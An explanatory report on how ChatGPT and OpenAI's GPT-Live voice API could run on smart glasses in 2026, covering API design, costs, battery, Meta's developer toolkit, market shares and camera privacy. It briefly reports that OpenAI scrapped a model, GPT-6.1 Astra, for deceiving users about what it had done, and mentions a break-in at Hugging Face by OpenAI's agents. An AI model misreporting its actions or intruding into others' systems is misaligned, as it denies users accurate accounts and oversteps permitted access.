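The Shift combined the briefing and the interview into a single story about ChatGPT moving beyond phones and laptops. They belong to one strategy, and Brockman talked about both kinds of device on 23 July. But readers could easily conclude from the combined story that OpenAI would soon have its own glasses or a deal with another glasses maker, and Brockman had said neither.

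| | Other makers' devices | OpenAI's own devices |
|---|---|---|
| Main occasion | Press briefing in New York, 23 July | Interview with Joanna Stern, online by 29 July |
| What Brockman said | OpenAI is "very interested", and its assistant should be on all devices | "We are building a family of devices" |
| Stage | Possible APIs very early | In development |
| Timing | None given | "Soon" |
| Products named | None | None |
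| Partners named | None | None in the interview; Jony Ive's role already public |
| Other evidence of the plan | Existing glasses that use OpenAI's models through the ordinary API | The purchase of io, the hiring of hardware engineers and a court filing on the first device |

OpenAI's commitment to its own hardware is by far the firmer of the two. "We are building" describes work already under way, and OpenAI has been spending money on it for years. The company could still cancel any one product, but if it released only one device, or nothing for several years, people could fairly say that Brockman had been wrong.

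He expressed an interest in other makers' glasses, a preference for having one assistant everywhere, and the idea that some new interfaces might come to exist. All of that could hold true even if ChatGPT never appeared on a pair of glasses. His statement still gives some indication of OpenAI's direction, because he is the company's president and he linked it to the API, which OpenAI already sells and knows how to run. Glasses makers had reason to watch for new interfaces, but not yet to design a product around them. OpenAI later gave developers access to the voice model behind the July launch, as described in *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*.

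## July to December 2026: how ChatGPT would run on another company's glasses

OpenAI released two voice models, GPT-Live-1 and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini, on 8 July 2026, about two weeks before Brockman's briefing. GPT-Live-1 became ChatGPT's default voice model for paying users, and the mini became the default for everyone else, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026). Outside developers did not get GPT-Live-1 until September. Glasses makers could then build on the same voice model as ChatGPT, but their customers still could not use their ChatGPT accounts on the glasses.

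### From taking turns to full duplex

Developers have usually built voice assistants as a chain of three programs. Speech recognition turns the user's words into text, a text model writes a reply, and a speech synthesizer reads it aloud. Each program waits for the one before it, so the delays add up. Converting speech to text also loses the speaker's tone and hesitations. To decide when the user has finished, the assistant often waits for a short silence. If the wait is too short, the assistant interrupts people who pause to think, but a longer wait delays every answer.

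ChatGPT's earlier voice mode no longer relied on this chain, but it still took turns with the user. It ran on a model from the time of GPT-4o (Willison, 2026, *Introducing GPT‑Live*), so by 2026 it was also well behind the models that answered typed questions.

GPT-Live is full duplex, meaning that one model takes in and produces sound continuously and can stop, carry on or stay silent at any moment. This matters more on a street than at a desk, because someone wearing glasses may break off mid-question to thank a shop assistant. OpenAI reported that GPT-Live-1 scored 30 percentage points higher than GPT-Realtime-2.1, an earlier OpenAI voice model for developers, on Full Duplex Bench, which tests how voice models handle pauses and interruptions. Speak, which makes a language tutor, found that the new model interrupted learners almost 80% less often than turn-based systems had. Neither result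 comes from glasses, whose microphones also pick up wind and traffic.

GPT-Live has to react within a fraction of a second, so it cannot spend ten seconds working something out. OpenAI therefore paired it with a stronger text model, as the title of *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* describes. If someone asks which of two trains arrives first, GPT-Live can reply that it is checking and keep talking while the text model searches the web. The text model returns its answer as text, and GPT-Live puts it into spoken words. OpenAI calls this delegation, and the model or agent that does the work is the backend. At first the backend was GPT-5.5. From the desktop release on 23 July, it could also be an agent such as Codex, a program that carries out tasks in several steps.

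The July version of GPT-Live, OpenAI's best voice model, lacked two features that would matter on glasses. It did not yet support connected apps and plugins, Thurrott reported, and users of OpenAI's own phone app had to use the older turn-based voice to share video or their screen.

### What developers got in September

OpenAI (2026) announced in its release notes that GPT-Live-1 became generally available in the API on 10 September. Developers choose a voice, write instructions for the conversation and pick a backend. They can pick the backend in two ways.

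With the simpler method, OpenAI runs the backend. GPT-Live passes the conversation to an OpenAI text model, which can search the web, read files, run code or call functions the developer has written. With the other method, client delegation, the developer runs the backend and may use any company's model. GPT-Live signals that it needs help but does not state the task, so the developer's software has to work that out from the transcript, according to OpenAI's guide to delegation. This would let a maker such as Rokid, which already offers several companies' models on its glasses, use GPT-Live as the voice for any of them.

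The voice model accepts sound and text but not images or video, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1*, the model's reference page. It costs $0.05 a minute, billed by the second, and the backend costs extra. OpenAI charges for the whole time a session is open, including pauses, time spent waiting for the backend and time when the user has muted the microphone.

OpenAI also limits how many conversations a developer can run at once, from 25 at first to 500 for the largest customers on the standard scale. A person who talks to their glasses for 20 minutes a day is in a session for 1/72 of the day, so 500 sessions could serve 36,000 people if their use were spread evenly. In practice use would be uneven, and if the busiest time of day is three times the average, 500 sessions could serve 12,000 people. A maker with a popular product would need to negotiate a higher limit.

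### The path of one question

Suppose that someone stops outside a restaurant, looks at it, and asks their glasses whether it is open on Thursday evening.

The wearer first taps the frame or says a wake phrase. GPT-Live can't listen for the phrase, because OpenAI's servers receive no sound until a session is open. The maker has to supply the trigger, according to OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions*. The maker's software also has to store the wearer's first words while the connection opens, or the model won't receive the start of the question.

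The glasses compress the sound and send it to the phone over Bluetooth. The maker's app on the phone asks the maker's server to open a session. The request goes through the server because anyone could extract the secret API key from an app. The server sends the key and the session's settings to OpenAI and passes the reply back to the phone. The phone then exchanges sound directly with OpenAI through WebRTC, which browsers use for video calls and OpenAI recommends for mobile apps. The maker's server can open a second connection to follow the transcript or steer the conversation.

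GPT-Live receives the question and delegates it to the backend. The backend needs a picture to identify "this place", so it calls a function that the maker has written for taking photographs. The phone app gets a photograph from the glasses and sends it to the backend, which must be a model that can read images. The backend reads the restaurant's name from the sign, searches the web for its opening hours and returns a sentence of text. GPT-Live says this aloud in its own words, and the sound travels through the phone to the speakers in the frame.

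If the wearer then says "book a table for two", OpenAI's backend sends a booking request to the maker's software, which has to check that the wearer has agreed, contact the restaurant's booking service and report whether the booking worked. The maker must also keep track of the task, because when a wearer interrupts with "actually, never mind", GPT-Live stops talking but the booking continues unless the maker's software cancels it.

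### What 20 minutes a day would involve

The prices and audio formats below are OpenAI's. The delays, power figures and pattern of use are assumptions, chosen to be plausible for camera glasses that rely on a phone, and a real product could differ from them by a factor of two or more. The assumed wearer asks 40 questions a day, each taking half a minute of session time, for a daily total of 20 minutes.

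**Delay.** The table follows a simple spoken question from the moment the wearer stops talking to the first sound of the answer.

| Step | Assumed delay |
|---|---|
| Glasses to phone | 0.10 s |
| Phone to OpenAI | 0.05 s |
| GPT-Live starts to answer | 0.50 s |
| OpenAI to phone | 0.05 s |
| Phone to the speakers in the glasses | 0.10 s |
| Total in an open session | 0.80 s |
| Opening a new session | 0.80 s |
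| Total for a first question | 1.60 s |

Opening the session adds to the wait even though it happens while the wearer is still speaking. If the app sends the stored speech to the model at the speed it was spoken, the whole question arrives 0.8 seconds late.

The restaurant question takes longer. A 200-kilobyte photograph takes 1.6 seconds to send over a one-megabit-per-second Bluetooth link, and another 0.2 seconds to reach OpenAI. If the backend needs three seconds to read the picture and search the web, the answer comes 5.6 seconds after the question in an open session and 6.4 seconds in a new one. Full duplex helps here, because GPT-Live can say within a second or two that it is looking. The maker could also have the glasses take a photograph whenever the wearer starts to speak, so that the picture is sent during the question. That would save up to 1.8 seconds, but the glasses would photograph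 people even when the question had nothing to do with what the wearer saw.

**Data.** By default, an app that uses a WebSocket, the alternative to WebRTC, sends OpenAI 24,000 16-bit samples of sound a second, which is 384 kilobits per second or 2.88 megabytes a minute. Twenty minutes of sound a day in each direction comes to 115 megabytes. The WebSocket connection encodes the sound as text characters, which adds a third and brings the total to 154 megabytes a day, or 4.6 gigabytes in a 30-day month.

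Few makers would send that much data over a mobile connection. WebRTC normally compresses speech, and assuming 32 kilobits per second, the same 20 minutes would use less than 10 megabytes a day. The Bluetooth link is often more limiting. Its usual mode for phone calls carries about 64 kilobits per second each way and samples speech 16,000 times a second at best, so the model would often receive poorer sound from glasses than from a laptop.

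Twenty minutes of voice a day at $0.05 a minute costs $1, or $30 a month for each wearer, excluding backend costs. Humane charged $24 a month for its pin, and ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month. A maker that sold glasses for $300 with the assistant included would spend the full price on voice within 300 days.

How the maker handles silence can change the daily cost a great deal. Keeping each session open for another half minute in case of a follow-up question would double the cost to $2. Closing it at once would save that money, but the next question would have to wait for a new session, and the app would have to supply the earlier conversation again. Making sessions very short saves little, because OpenAI charges for 15 seconds as soon as an app opens a session through WebRTC, so each one costs at least 1.25 cents.

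The backend can be almost free or quite expensive. The next table uses OpenAI's list prices for three GPT-6 models. It assumes that GPT-Live delegates half of the 40 questions, that each delegated question needs 2,000 tokens of input and 200 of output, and that a picture counts as 1,000 tokens. A token is a short piece of text, about three-quarters of an English word. Web searches would cost extra.

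| Backend | 20 delegated questions a day | 10 photographs a day | One picture a second for 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.006 | $0.001 | $0.12 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $0.12 | $0.02 | $2.40 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.60 | $0.10 | $12.00 |

Occasional photographs add little to the cost. With Sol, the middle model, voice, questions and photographs together cost $1.14 a day, and voice accounts for nearly nine-tenths of that. For a continuous view, processing one picture a second with Sol would cost more than twice as much as the voice, and even Luna would add $3.60 a month. The Bluetooth link assumed above would also be too slow, since each picture takes 1.6 seconds to send. The maker would have to shrink the pictures or connect the glasses over Wi-Fi, which uses more power.

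**Battery.** These estimates are based on a 0.6 watt-hour battery (about 160 milliamp-hours), a typical size for glasses of this kind. If the microphones, speakers and Bluetooth together draw 0.1 watts during a conversation, 20 minutes uses about 6% of a charge. Ten photographs use less than 1%. Listening for a wake phrase draws far less power, perhaps 0.005 watts, but over a 16-hour day it would use 13%, about twice as much as the conversation. If Wi-Fi draws an extra watt, sending pictures over it for 20 minutes would use another 56%.

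These figures make continuous conversation with an assistant impractical on this API. Keeping a session open for 16 hours a day would cost $48 a day in voice charges and need more than two and a half times the battery's capacity. Glasses makers will have to build assistants that stay idle most of the time and activate for a question, even if they promise awareness of the wearer's surroundings.

### Signing in with a ChatGPT account

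The September API provides model access. GPT-Live starts each session with only the instructions and history that the maker's software supplies. That history can include up to 128 earlier text messages, totaling up to 8,192 tokens. A maker can therefore build an assistant that remembers last week's questions, but the maker has to store the history.

OpenAI has published one part of what account access would need, a feature called Sign in with ChatGPT. It lets people log in to another company's product with their ChatGPT identity, much as they might with a Google account. The other company receives the person's name, email address and any profile picture, but not their conversations, memory or files, according to OpenAI's *Sign in with ChatGPT*. The first partners included Airtable, GitLab, HubSpot, Notion, Supabase and Vercel, all makers of software for businesses or programmers.

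A second permission covers payment. On 29 September, at DevDay, its annual developer conference, OpenAI announced that people could use their ChatGPT plan's included usage in partners' products. *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) counted about 15 initial partners, while ifeng's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026), a Chinese rundown of the event, counted 16. OpenAI says that sharing is off until the user turns it on, and that users can cap how much a partner's product may consume.

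This may be OpenAI's most important announcement of the year for glasses makers, even though it wasn't about glasses. In the worked example, the maker pays $30 a month for each wearer's voice use. If wearers could use a ChatGPT plan they already had, a small company could offer a good assistant without selling its own subscription. OpenAI would have to agree to count GPT-Live minutes towards the plan, and it would have reason to hesitate, because 20 minutes a day at API prices costs more than a Plus subscription.

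Memory is the harder part. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* describes one case in which memories leave ChatGPT. When someone uses a connected app inside ChatGPT, the app may receive relevant memories if the user's settings permit it. On glasses, the conversation would take place in the maker's product, and the memories would need to reach it from ChatGPT. OpenAI already has ways to handle similar requests, which could be extended to memory. HubSpot can ask for access to a customer's ChatGPT advertising account, and websites that people build with ChatGPT can ask to use a visitor's connected apps. Each request needs its own approval. OpenAI could let makers request memories in the same way, or run the voice session inside the user's account so that the maker never handles the memories. Either looks more like a policy decision than an engineering problem.

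The Siri integration supports that view. Once a user links a ChatGPT account, OpenAI sends their name, email address, profile image and billing plan to the device. But that link depends on an agreement with one very large partner, so it doesn't help a start-up that makes glasses.

### What a Dot could do for someone wearing glasses

An OpenAI account can now include a Dot, the company's newest product. A Dot is a personal agent that stays active between conversations, remembers what it has learned and works through the email, calendar and other services its owner connects. OpenAI launched Dots at DevDay for subscribers to its more expensive plans and on 2 December opened them to people paying $20 a month, according to Fortune.

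Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, tried a Dot before the launch. It turned down an invitation to a radio show because of a clash with his schedule, and drafted an email to a lawyer about a holiday policy. It also helped complete an insurance broker's form by finding his lease, looking things up on city websites and checking budget documents, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* also mentions travel arrangements and debugging.

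In the restaurant example, model access lets the glasses find out that the restaurant is open on Thursday. With account access and a Dot, the wearer could ask whether Thursday suits everyone, and the Dot could check the calendar, find the email in which a friend mentioned an allergy, and send the invitation. A maker that wanted to offer this on its own would lack the necessary connections, as Humane did, and would also have to persuade customers to trust it with their email.

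OpenAI released the Codex Harness, the framework underlying Dots, as open source at DevDay. A glasses maker could run its own agent on that framework and connect it to GPT-Live through client delegation. The agent might work much like a Dot, but it would start with no information about any customer.

Glasses would also make an agent's mistakes harder to catch. Someone at a computer can check the sent folder to see whether an invitation went out, but someone walking down a street in glasses without a display would have to rely on what the agent tells them until they take out their phone. The day before DevDay, OpenAI said it had scrapped a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done. Dots run on GPT-6 Astra, which the company describes as much better aligned.

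### Waking, running in the background and using the camera

Two companies control an app's system access on glasses. The glasses maker controls the wake phrase and the built-in microphones and camera, and Apple or Google controls the phone, where the app mostly runs.

Both phone operating systems restrict an app's use of the microphone when the app is not on the screen. An app can generally continue a voice session that the user has started, but starting one from the background is harder, and the system may suspend an idle app to save power. These limits are awkward for glasses, which are meant to let people leave the phone in a pocket. A maker can design around some of them for its own accessory.

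By autumn 2026 there were two practical ways to use ChatGPT's voice on glasses, and each lacked what the other had.

| | The maker's app uses the GPT-Live API | The glasses serve as a headset for the ChatGPT app |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of integration | Model access | Account access, through the phone |
| ChatGPT memory and subscription | No | Yes |
| Who pays for the voice | The maker | The user's plan, within its limits |
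| Waking from the glasses | Yes, if the maker builds it | Usually not, unless the phone offers a shortcut |
| Camera in the glasses | Yes, through the backend | No |
| The phone's other apps | Only those the maker connects | Only services connected to ChatGPT, where voice supports them |

The second method needs no agreement with OpenAI. Almost any glasses with microphones and speakers can act as a Bluetooth headset, so the owner can start ChatGPT Voice on their phone and talk through the glasses. For someone who only wants conversation, this is cheaper than anything a maker could build on the API, and it includes their ChatGPT history. It also makes the API version harder to sell unless it does something useful with the camera.

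An interface for wearables would have to combine the two columns. It would let the glasses open a session in the wearer's own account, accept pictures from the maker's camera and signal the maker's software when to take one.

OpenAI had published no toolkit for wearables by late October. Its developer overview listed connections for browsers, mobile apps, servers and telephone calls, and the closest thing to a wearable toolkit there was another company's software kit for building GPT-Live apps on the iPhone. OpenAI's integration guide shows that the listed partners, including LiveKit, Twilio and Telnyx, run voice and telephone services. None of the 25 launches in ifeng's rundown of DevDay, the natural occasion for an announcement, was for wearables, and neither were any of the conference sessions OpenAI described on its website.

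There is no sign that this changed in November or the first days of December. OpenAI may have made progress internally on the APIs that Brockman called "very early" in July, and it could have been testing them privately with a manufacturer. Through public channels, a glasses maker that wanted its customers to use their own ChatGPT accounts could do little more than fill in the interest form at the bottom of OpenAI's sign-in page.

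## Autumn 2026: which glasses and gadgets can admit ChatGPT

Meta makes most of the world's smart glasses and ships them with its own assistant, Meta AI. Whether ChatGPT can do more on glasses than hold a conversation therefore depends more on Meta's rules for outside apps than on the plans of the small companies that might welcome an API from OpenAI.

### Meta's share of the market

The research firm Counterpoint found that shipments of AI glasses rose 263% from a year earlier in the first half of 2026. Its category includes augmented-reality models, but glasses without a display made up 96% of the total, according to Tang (2026) in *Global AI Glasses Shipments Surge 263% YoY in H1 2026*. Meta shipped 94% of the glasses without a display, as Horne (2026) noted in *The smart glasses market has more than doubled in the last year*. Those glasses alone gave Meta about 90% of the whole category.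 The Chinese news outlet 财联社 also reported a share of over 90% in *机构：全球AI眼镜上半年出货量同比增长263% Meta出货量占比超90%* (2026).

Omdia, another research firm, estimated that manufacturers shipped 4.2 million AI glasses in the same six months and that Meta accounted for over 80% of them, according to Telecompaper's *Over 4 mln AI glasses ship in H1, Meta takes 80%*. *Meta guida il mercato degli AI glasses* (2026), from the Italian trade publication Engage, gives the same total, with a share of 81.3% for Meta and growth of 127%. That growth figure is far below the other firm's 263%, so the two firms probably count different products or started from different totals for 2025. Both put Meta far ahead of other makers, which together shipped about 785,000 pairs on Omdia's numbers.

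Shipment figures include some glasses that are unsold or unused, but they are still the best available guide to which companies' rules affect the most wearers.

### What Meta lets an outside assistant do

Outside developers reach Meta's glasses through the Wearables Device Access Toolkit, software they add to an iPhone or Android app. When Meta announced the toolkit in 2025, developers could expect to send pictures from the glasses' camera to another company's AI model, according to UploadVR's *Meta's New SDK Will Let Developers Build Apps For Its Smart Glasses*. Version 1.0 began rolling out on 30 September 2026 after a year in preview, according to Meta's *Frequently Asked Questions*. It covers the Ray-Ban Meta, the Meta Ray-Ban Display and two Oakley models.

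OpenAI could add the toolkit to its own ChatGPT app without needing the new APIs Brockman talked about in July. Because people have already signed in to the app, wearers would have their ChatGPT history and subscription together with the camera in their glasses. Neither the GPT-Live API nor a plain Bluetooth connection offers that combination.

The **microphone** is the easiest part, because Meta's glasses can act as an ordinary Bluetooth headset. An app needs only the phone's usual microphone permission, according to Meta's developer documentation. But the sound reaches the app at 8,000 samples a second, a third of the default rate for GPT-Live. This removes all sound above 4,000 hertz, including much of what distinguishes an "s" from an "f". While the microphone is on, the speakers drop to the same quality, so ChatGPT would sound as if it were on an old telephone line. The glasses do filter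 out background noise and other people's voices, which should help the model follow the wearer.

Meta is testing a better method that sends the camera's video together with sound sampled at least 16,000 times a second. In October, Meta did not yet support this method in public apps.

**Camera.** Meta controls permission to use the camera. The outside app sends the wearer to the Meta AI app, where they can allow access once, allow it always or refuse. If they allow it, the outside app can receive video of up to 720 by 1,280 pixels at up to 30 frames a second, or take a photograph while the video is running. That is enough to read a restaurant's sign, although a poor connection lowers the quality. Meta's sample code for the iPhone waits two seconds for the microphone connection to settle before it turns on the camera, so the first question about something the wearer can see would take longer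 to answer than later ones.

The wake phrase "Hey Meta" belongs to the glasses' own system, according to Meta's *Session lifecycle*. Outside apps run in sessions, which wearers normally start from the phone. The glasses can run only one session at a time, and the system can pause or stop it when another feature needs the glasses, without telling the app why. Folding the glasses ends the session and unfolding them does not restart it, so someone who takes off and folds their glasses at lunch would have to start ChatGPT again afterwards.

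Meta has a partial solution. The feature list it published with the toolkit's Android code includes "Voice Invocations", which let "Hey Meta" launch or activate an outside app. Wearers might then be able to ask for ChatGPT by name and leave the phone in a pocket. They would still have to go through Meta's assistant first, and asking Meta AI the question directly would be quicker.

**Background use.** An app can keep working with the glasses when it is not on the phone's screen if the developer turns on the relevant Bluetooth setting. Given this and the session rules, ChatGPT could continue a conversation in the background but could not wait there all day for its own wake phrase.

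The toolkit lets developers build a good deal, but in the autumn they could not offer their work to most wearers. Meta had let selected partners begin shipping integrations, according to its *Build Apps that See, Hear, and Respond*. Everyone else could share their work only with invited testers or with people who had switched their glasses to a developer mode. In November Meta was still telling developers that public submissions would open "soon".

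Apple's licensing programme for accessories was another obstacle. Meta warned in its October documentation that Apple would reject any iPhone app containing the toolkit, because the toolkit uses a part of the iPhone's software covered by that programme. Meta said it planned to support the App Store in future, but until it did, OpenAI could not put the toolkit in its regular iPhone app.

### Whether Meta would approve ChatGPT

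The acceptable-use policy that Meta updated on 22 September 2026 does not list rival assistants among prohibited uses. It bans apps that record people secretly and requires Meta's prior approval for apps that identify people by face or voice. ChatGPT could comply with both rules.

Meta would still decide whether to allow ChatGPT on its glasses. Under developer terms dated 6 October 2025, Meta must review every integration before general release, and approval is "solely within our discretion". Meta may also review each integration at least once a year and, in some circumstances, audit the developer's computer systems, with physical access if necessary. OpenAI might find that hard to accept from a direct competitor. Developers may use data from the glasses only to provide or improve what the wearer asked for, or to comply with the law, so OpenAI would have little scope to train its general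 models on what Meta's cameras capture.

Meta has a commercial reason to keep people talking to Meta AI. It also has a reason to approve ChatGPT, because a toolkit that excludes one of the world's most popular apps will look less useful to other developers. The toolkit's terms allow Meta to approve or reject ChatGPT, and a developer that built its business on the toolkit would have little protection if Meta later withdrew its approval.

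Meta offers two other, more limited ways to bring ChatGPT to its glasses. Meta AI Connectors, which are in preview, let Meta AI call on an outside service during a conversation. Meta AI would decide when to use ChatGPT, much as Siri does. Developers can also build web apps for the Meta Ray-Ban Display, the model with a screen. A wearer could dictate a question to such an app and read ChatGPT's answer, but web apps cannot use the camera or microphone directly, according to Meta's October documentation.

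### Google, Apple and Amazon

Google's operating system for headsets and glasses, Android XR, uses Gemini as its assistant. Google is working with Samsung and eyewear brands including Warby Parker and Gentle Monster. The glasses were close to release but not yet out on 22 September, according to *As Android XR nears, smart glasses are only getting more popular* (Schoon, 2026). They offer calls, translation and answers to questions about what the wearer sees, according to *smart glasses* (The Korea Daily, 2026). These features will therefore compete directly with anything ChatGPT might do on the glasses.

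Google's approach for developers resembles Meta's. In the tools it previewed in December 2025, an Android app runs on the phone, projects its interface onto the glasses and can use their microphone and camera with the wearer's permission. ChatGPT could work this way. Google reserves "Hey Google" for its own assistant, but Android phones let their owners choose ChatGPT as the default assistant, which opens with a button or gesture. If Google extended that choice to glasses, ChatGPT would be much closer to system access on them than on Meta's glasses. Google may not do so, since Gemini is one of the main reasons to buy the glasses.

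Apple does not sell glasses yet, so it has no rules for assistants on them. The Korea Daily expects Apple's first pair in 2027. ChatGPT's arrangement with Siri suggests that Apple would let ChatGPT answer some questions, but that Apple would keep control of the microphone and camera. Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI makes even this limited access less likely.

Amazon's Echo Frames, first sold in 2019, have microphones and speakers but no camera. They respond to Alexa's wake word, but owners can also use them as a Bluetooth headset for ChatGPT Voice.

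### Makers without a leading model

For small makers, ChatGPT is a selling point rather than a rival, because buyers already know the name and few of these companies could train a model as good as OpenAI's. Rokid's decision to offer ChatGPT alongside three competitors is typical of this group.

Some of these makers also let independent programmers add an assistant. The start-up Mentra has an operating system for smart glasses, MentraOS, which has also run on the G1 from Even Realities, whose glasses have displays and no camera. A programmer registers an app with Mentra, gives a server address and lists the data the app needs. When someone starts the app, Mentra's cloud service forwards the wearer's speech and button presses to that server and sends text back to the display. The server could pass the wearer's words to an OpenAI model or any other. This is only model access, but it lets a single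 programmer put an OpenAI model on a pair of glasses without negotiating with OpenAI.

The table lists the main products and the most direct way for ChatGPT or its models to run on them.

| Glasses | Assistant or models | Route for ChatGPT in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Ray-Ban and Oakley models | Meta AI | Bluetooth headset; camera through the toolkit, not yet open to all developers |
| Android XR glasses | Gemini | An Android app, with the wearer's permission |
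| Apple's expected glasses | Not announced | None yet |
| Amazon Echo Frames | Alexa | Bluetooth headset |
| Rokid | ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen | Supplied by Rokid, apparently as model access |
| Solos AirGo Vision | GPT-4o when announced in 2024 | Model access |
| Brilliant Labs Frame | Several, including OpenAI's | Model access |
| Glasses running MentraOS | Depends on the app | Model access through an outside developer |
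| Nothing's planned camera glasses | ChatGPT, according to a leak | Unknown |

Volkswagen has offered ChatGPT through its cars' voice assistant since 2024, using technology from the speech-software company Cerence. Drivers don't need a ChatGPT account, so this too is model access.

### The Nothing leak

On 14 October 2026 Android Authority reported that Roland Quandt, who regularly leaks details of unreleased gadgets, had posted on Bluesky that Nothing was preparing two pairs of smart glasses. Nothing is a phone maker that built shortcuts to ChatGPT into its earbuds in 2024. The first pair would have no camera, but would play audio, handle calls, give access to the phone's voice assistant and have lenses that darken in bright light. The second would add a camera, ChatGPT and translation (Keverenge, 2026, *Nothing's first smart glasses leak reveals two very different bets*).

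Earlier reports cited by Keverenge said that Nothing was aiming to release its first glasses in 2027 and planned to leave the AI processing to a phone and the cloud. She wrote that it was unclear how deeply ChatGPT would be integrated. "ChatGPT" in a leaked list of features could mean an OpenAI model that Nothing pays for through the API, or a button that opens the ChatGPT app on the phone. The company could build either without a special agreement, so the leak is not evidence that OpenAI has found a partner for the interfaces Brockman described.

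The phone maker Nothing is still one of the more plausible candidates. It controls the software on both its phones and its accessories, so it could let the glasses open ChatGPT from a locked phone or keep a session running in the background. Most small glasses makers cannot change the phone's software. Nothing would lose this advantage with buyers who own an iPhone or a Samsung phone, who far outnumber its own customers.

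No glasses maker appears to have announced a direct agreement with OpenAI between the July briefing and early December. The products that already use OpenAI's models do not need one, but an agreement would matter if a maker wanted customers to sign in with their ChatGPT accounts or wanted lower prices for voice.

### How many wearers OpenAI could reach

Under Brockman's plan to work with other manufacturers, OpenAI can reach most people who wear smart glasses only if those manufacturers include Meta. Agreements with every other maker would have covered less than a fifth of the glasses shipped in the first half of 2026 by Omdia's figures, and less than a tenth by Counterpoint's.

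Even those shares overstate how many glasses could admit ChatGPT. They include glasses sold in mainland China, where OpenAI does not offer its services and makers use Chinese models, and products from companies that have their own assistants. The 785,000 pairs are equivalent to about 0.5% of the 150 million people who, by OpenAI's count, use ChatGPT's voice and dictation features each week. In the short run, OpenAI would learn from agreements with small makers how people use an assistant in glasses, but it would gain few users.

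OpenAI doesn't need agreements with manufacturers to let people talk to ChatGPT through their glasses, since even Meta's glasses can serve as a headset for the ChatGPT app. The app mainly lacks access to the camera, and some new glasses don't have one. Keverenge reported that Meta recently introduced the Ray-Ban Meta Audio, which omits the camera in exchange for a lighter frame and longer battery life. With such glasses, a special integration would mostly save the wearer from taking out the phone to start a conversation.

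Omdia expects more competition, according to Telecompaper. A smaller market share for Meta would not necessarily help OpenAI, because the largest companies entering the market are Apple and Google (with Samsung). If they take customers from Meta, most wearers will still own glasses whose platform belongs to a company with its own assistant to promote. OpenAI would gain more if companies such as Rokid and Nothing grew quickly, or if Meta and Google gave ChatGPT the same access to their glasses that their own assistants have.

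## September 2026: the dispute over cameras and microphones

Sam Altman dislikes the kind of product OpenAI wants to put ChatGPT on. Gizmodo's *Looks Like Smart Glasses Are a ‘No’ for OpenAI* quotes him from an interview released on 1 September 2026: "I find it very uncomfortable talking to people with a camera and a light." TechRadar's *‘I find it very uncomfortable’* reports that he also said he does not wear smart glasses.

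The interview opened a new podcast by the technology journalist Alex Heath. It covered OpenAI's next models, personal devices, robots and the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to Sources' *Trailer*. Heath tried to get Altman to talk about the devices OpenAI is developing with Jony Ive. Altman replied that some things belong on a desk, some in a pocket and some on the body, and that OpenAI would take time to release them all, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼：不喜欢智能眼镜 和戴着摄像机的人交谈很不舒服* (2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's report.

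Altman's reason was personal discomfort, and the reports don't quote him further on it. TechRadar columnist Eric Hal Schwartz made a fuller argument. He wrote that people usually notice when someone points a phone at them, but camera glasses look ordinary and sit directly between two people who are talking, so the other person has to wonder whether the glasses are filming. Altman may well have meant the same thing. He also mentioned the light, which makers added to reassure people. It shows that the camera is on, but the other person still has no say in whether they are filmed.

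Gizmodo concluded that glasses were unlikely to rank high among OpenAI's products, but noted that Altman had not ruled them out. At an earlier OpenAI town hall, he said he did not "yet feel ready" to wear glasses that record everything, according to Rude Vulture's *Sam Altman*. Rude Vulture is a minor site, but if it quoted him correctly, "yet" suggests he expected his view to change.

### Whether the positions conflict

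Reports of the July briefing suggested that an assistant in glasses needs the camera to understand the wearer's surroundings, and unnamed sources have said that OpenAI's own speaker has a camera too. Altman's discomfort is hard to reconcile with a camera in glasses, but less so with one in a speaker.

A speaker in a kitchen mostly picks up the people who live there, who know about it. At least one of them chose to buy it and can unplug it or turn it to the wall. Someone wearing glasses passes hundreds of strangers in a day, none of whom can switch the glasses off. Altman was talking about face-to-face conversation, where the camera points at the other person's eyes, and a speaker on a shelf does not intrude in that way.

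The difference is smaller for guests, children and cleaners, who did not choose the speaker and may not know that it has a camera. A speaker could also watch a room for hours, whereas battery life limits glasses to short sessions. Altman has said that OpenAI's first device will be aware of its owner's whole life. Fortune (2025) reported that it would learn when to filter things out and when to ask for input, but it would have to collect information before it could filter it. MacRumors' *Jony Ive and Sam Altman Discuss AI Device* (2025) listed a rumour of a pocket-sized gadget with microphones and cameras. If OpenAI sold one, its owner would carry it into the same cafés and offices as a pair of glasses, and Altman's objection would apply to it too.

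Schwartz took the September remark as a clue that OpenAI would make a wearable without a camera. That would be consistent with the remark, but it is a guess.

How much a camera intrudes also depends on what it is used for. Willison (2026) quoted the journalist Nilay Patel's argument that augmented reality glasses must record everything the wearer sees, and that perhaps companies should not build them for that reason. The argument is strong for glasses that continuously label the wearer's surroundings. An assistant that answers questions doesn't have to film continuously and can take one photograph when the wearer asks about a sign. People standing near the sign will still be in the photograph.

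### What people have done with camera glasses

The best-known demonstration of face recognition with smart glasses came from two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, in autumn 2024. They streamed video from Ray-Ban Meta glasses to Instagram, where their program detected faces. PimEyes, a public face search engine, found web pages with matching photographs, and a language model extracted a likely name from those pages. The program then looked up the name in people-search databases and sent home addresses and telephone numbers to the students' phones. The students said they identified dozens of people this way. They did not publish the code, and their own demonstration does not show how often the system would name the wrong person.

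The glasses supplied only an inconspicuous camera, and other companies' services identified people from its images, so the risk is hard for any one company to remove. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) forbid customers from using image or video input to help identify a person or infer private information about them. The students' language model worked on text that a face search engine had already found, so a ban limited to image and video input would not clearly have covered it, though other policies might have.

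Covert filming does not require face recognition. Tom's Guide's *I find it very uncomfortable talking to people with a camera* mentioned reports of wearers recording and harassing women. According to 凤凰网, some venues have announced plans to ban smart glasses, and Instagram has promised to act against harassing videos filmed with them, often pranks or chat-up lines. Business Insider found that Instagram had not yet fully dealt with the problem. EssilorLuxottica, which makes Ray-Bans, sold more than seven million AI glasses in 2025, so even rare abuse would affect many people.

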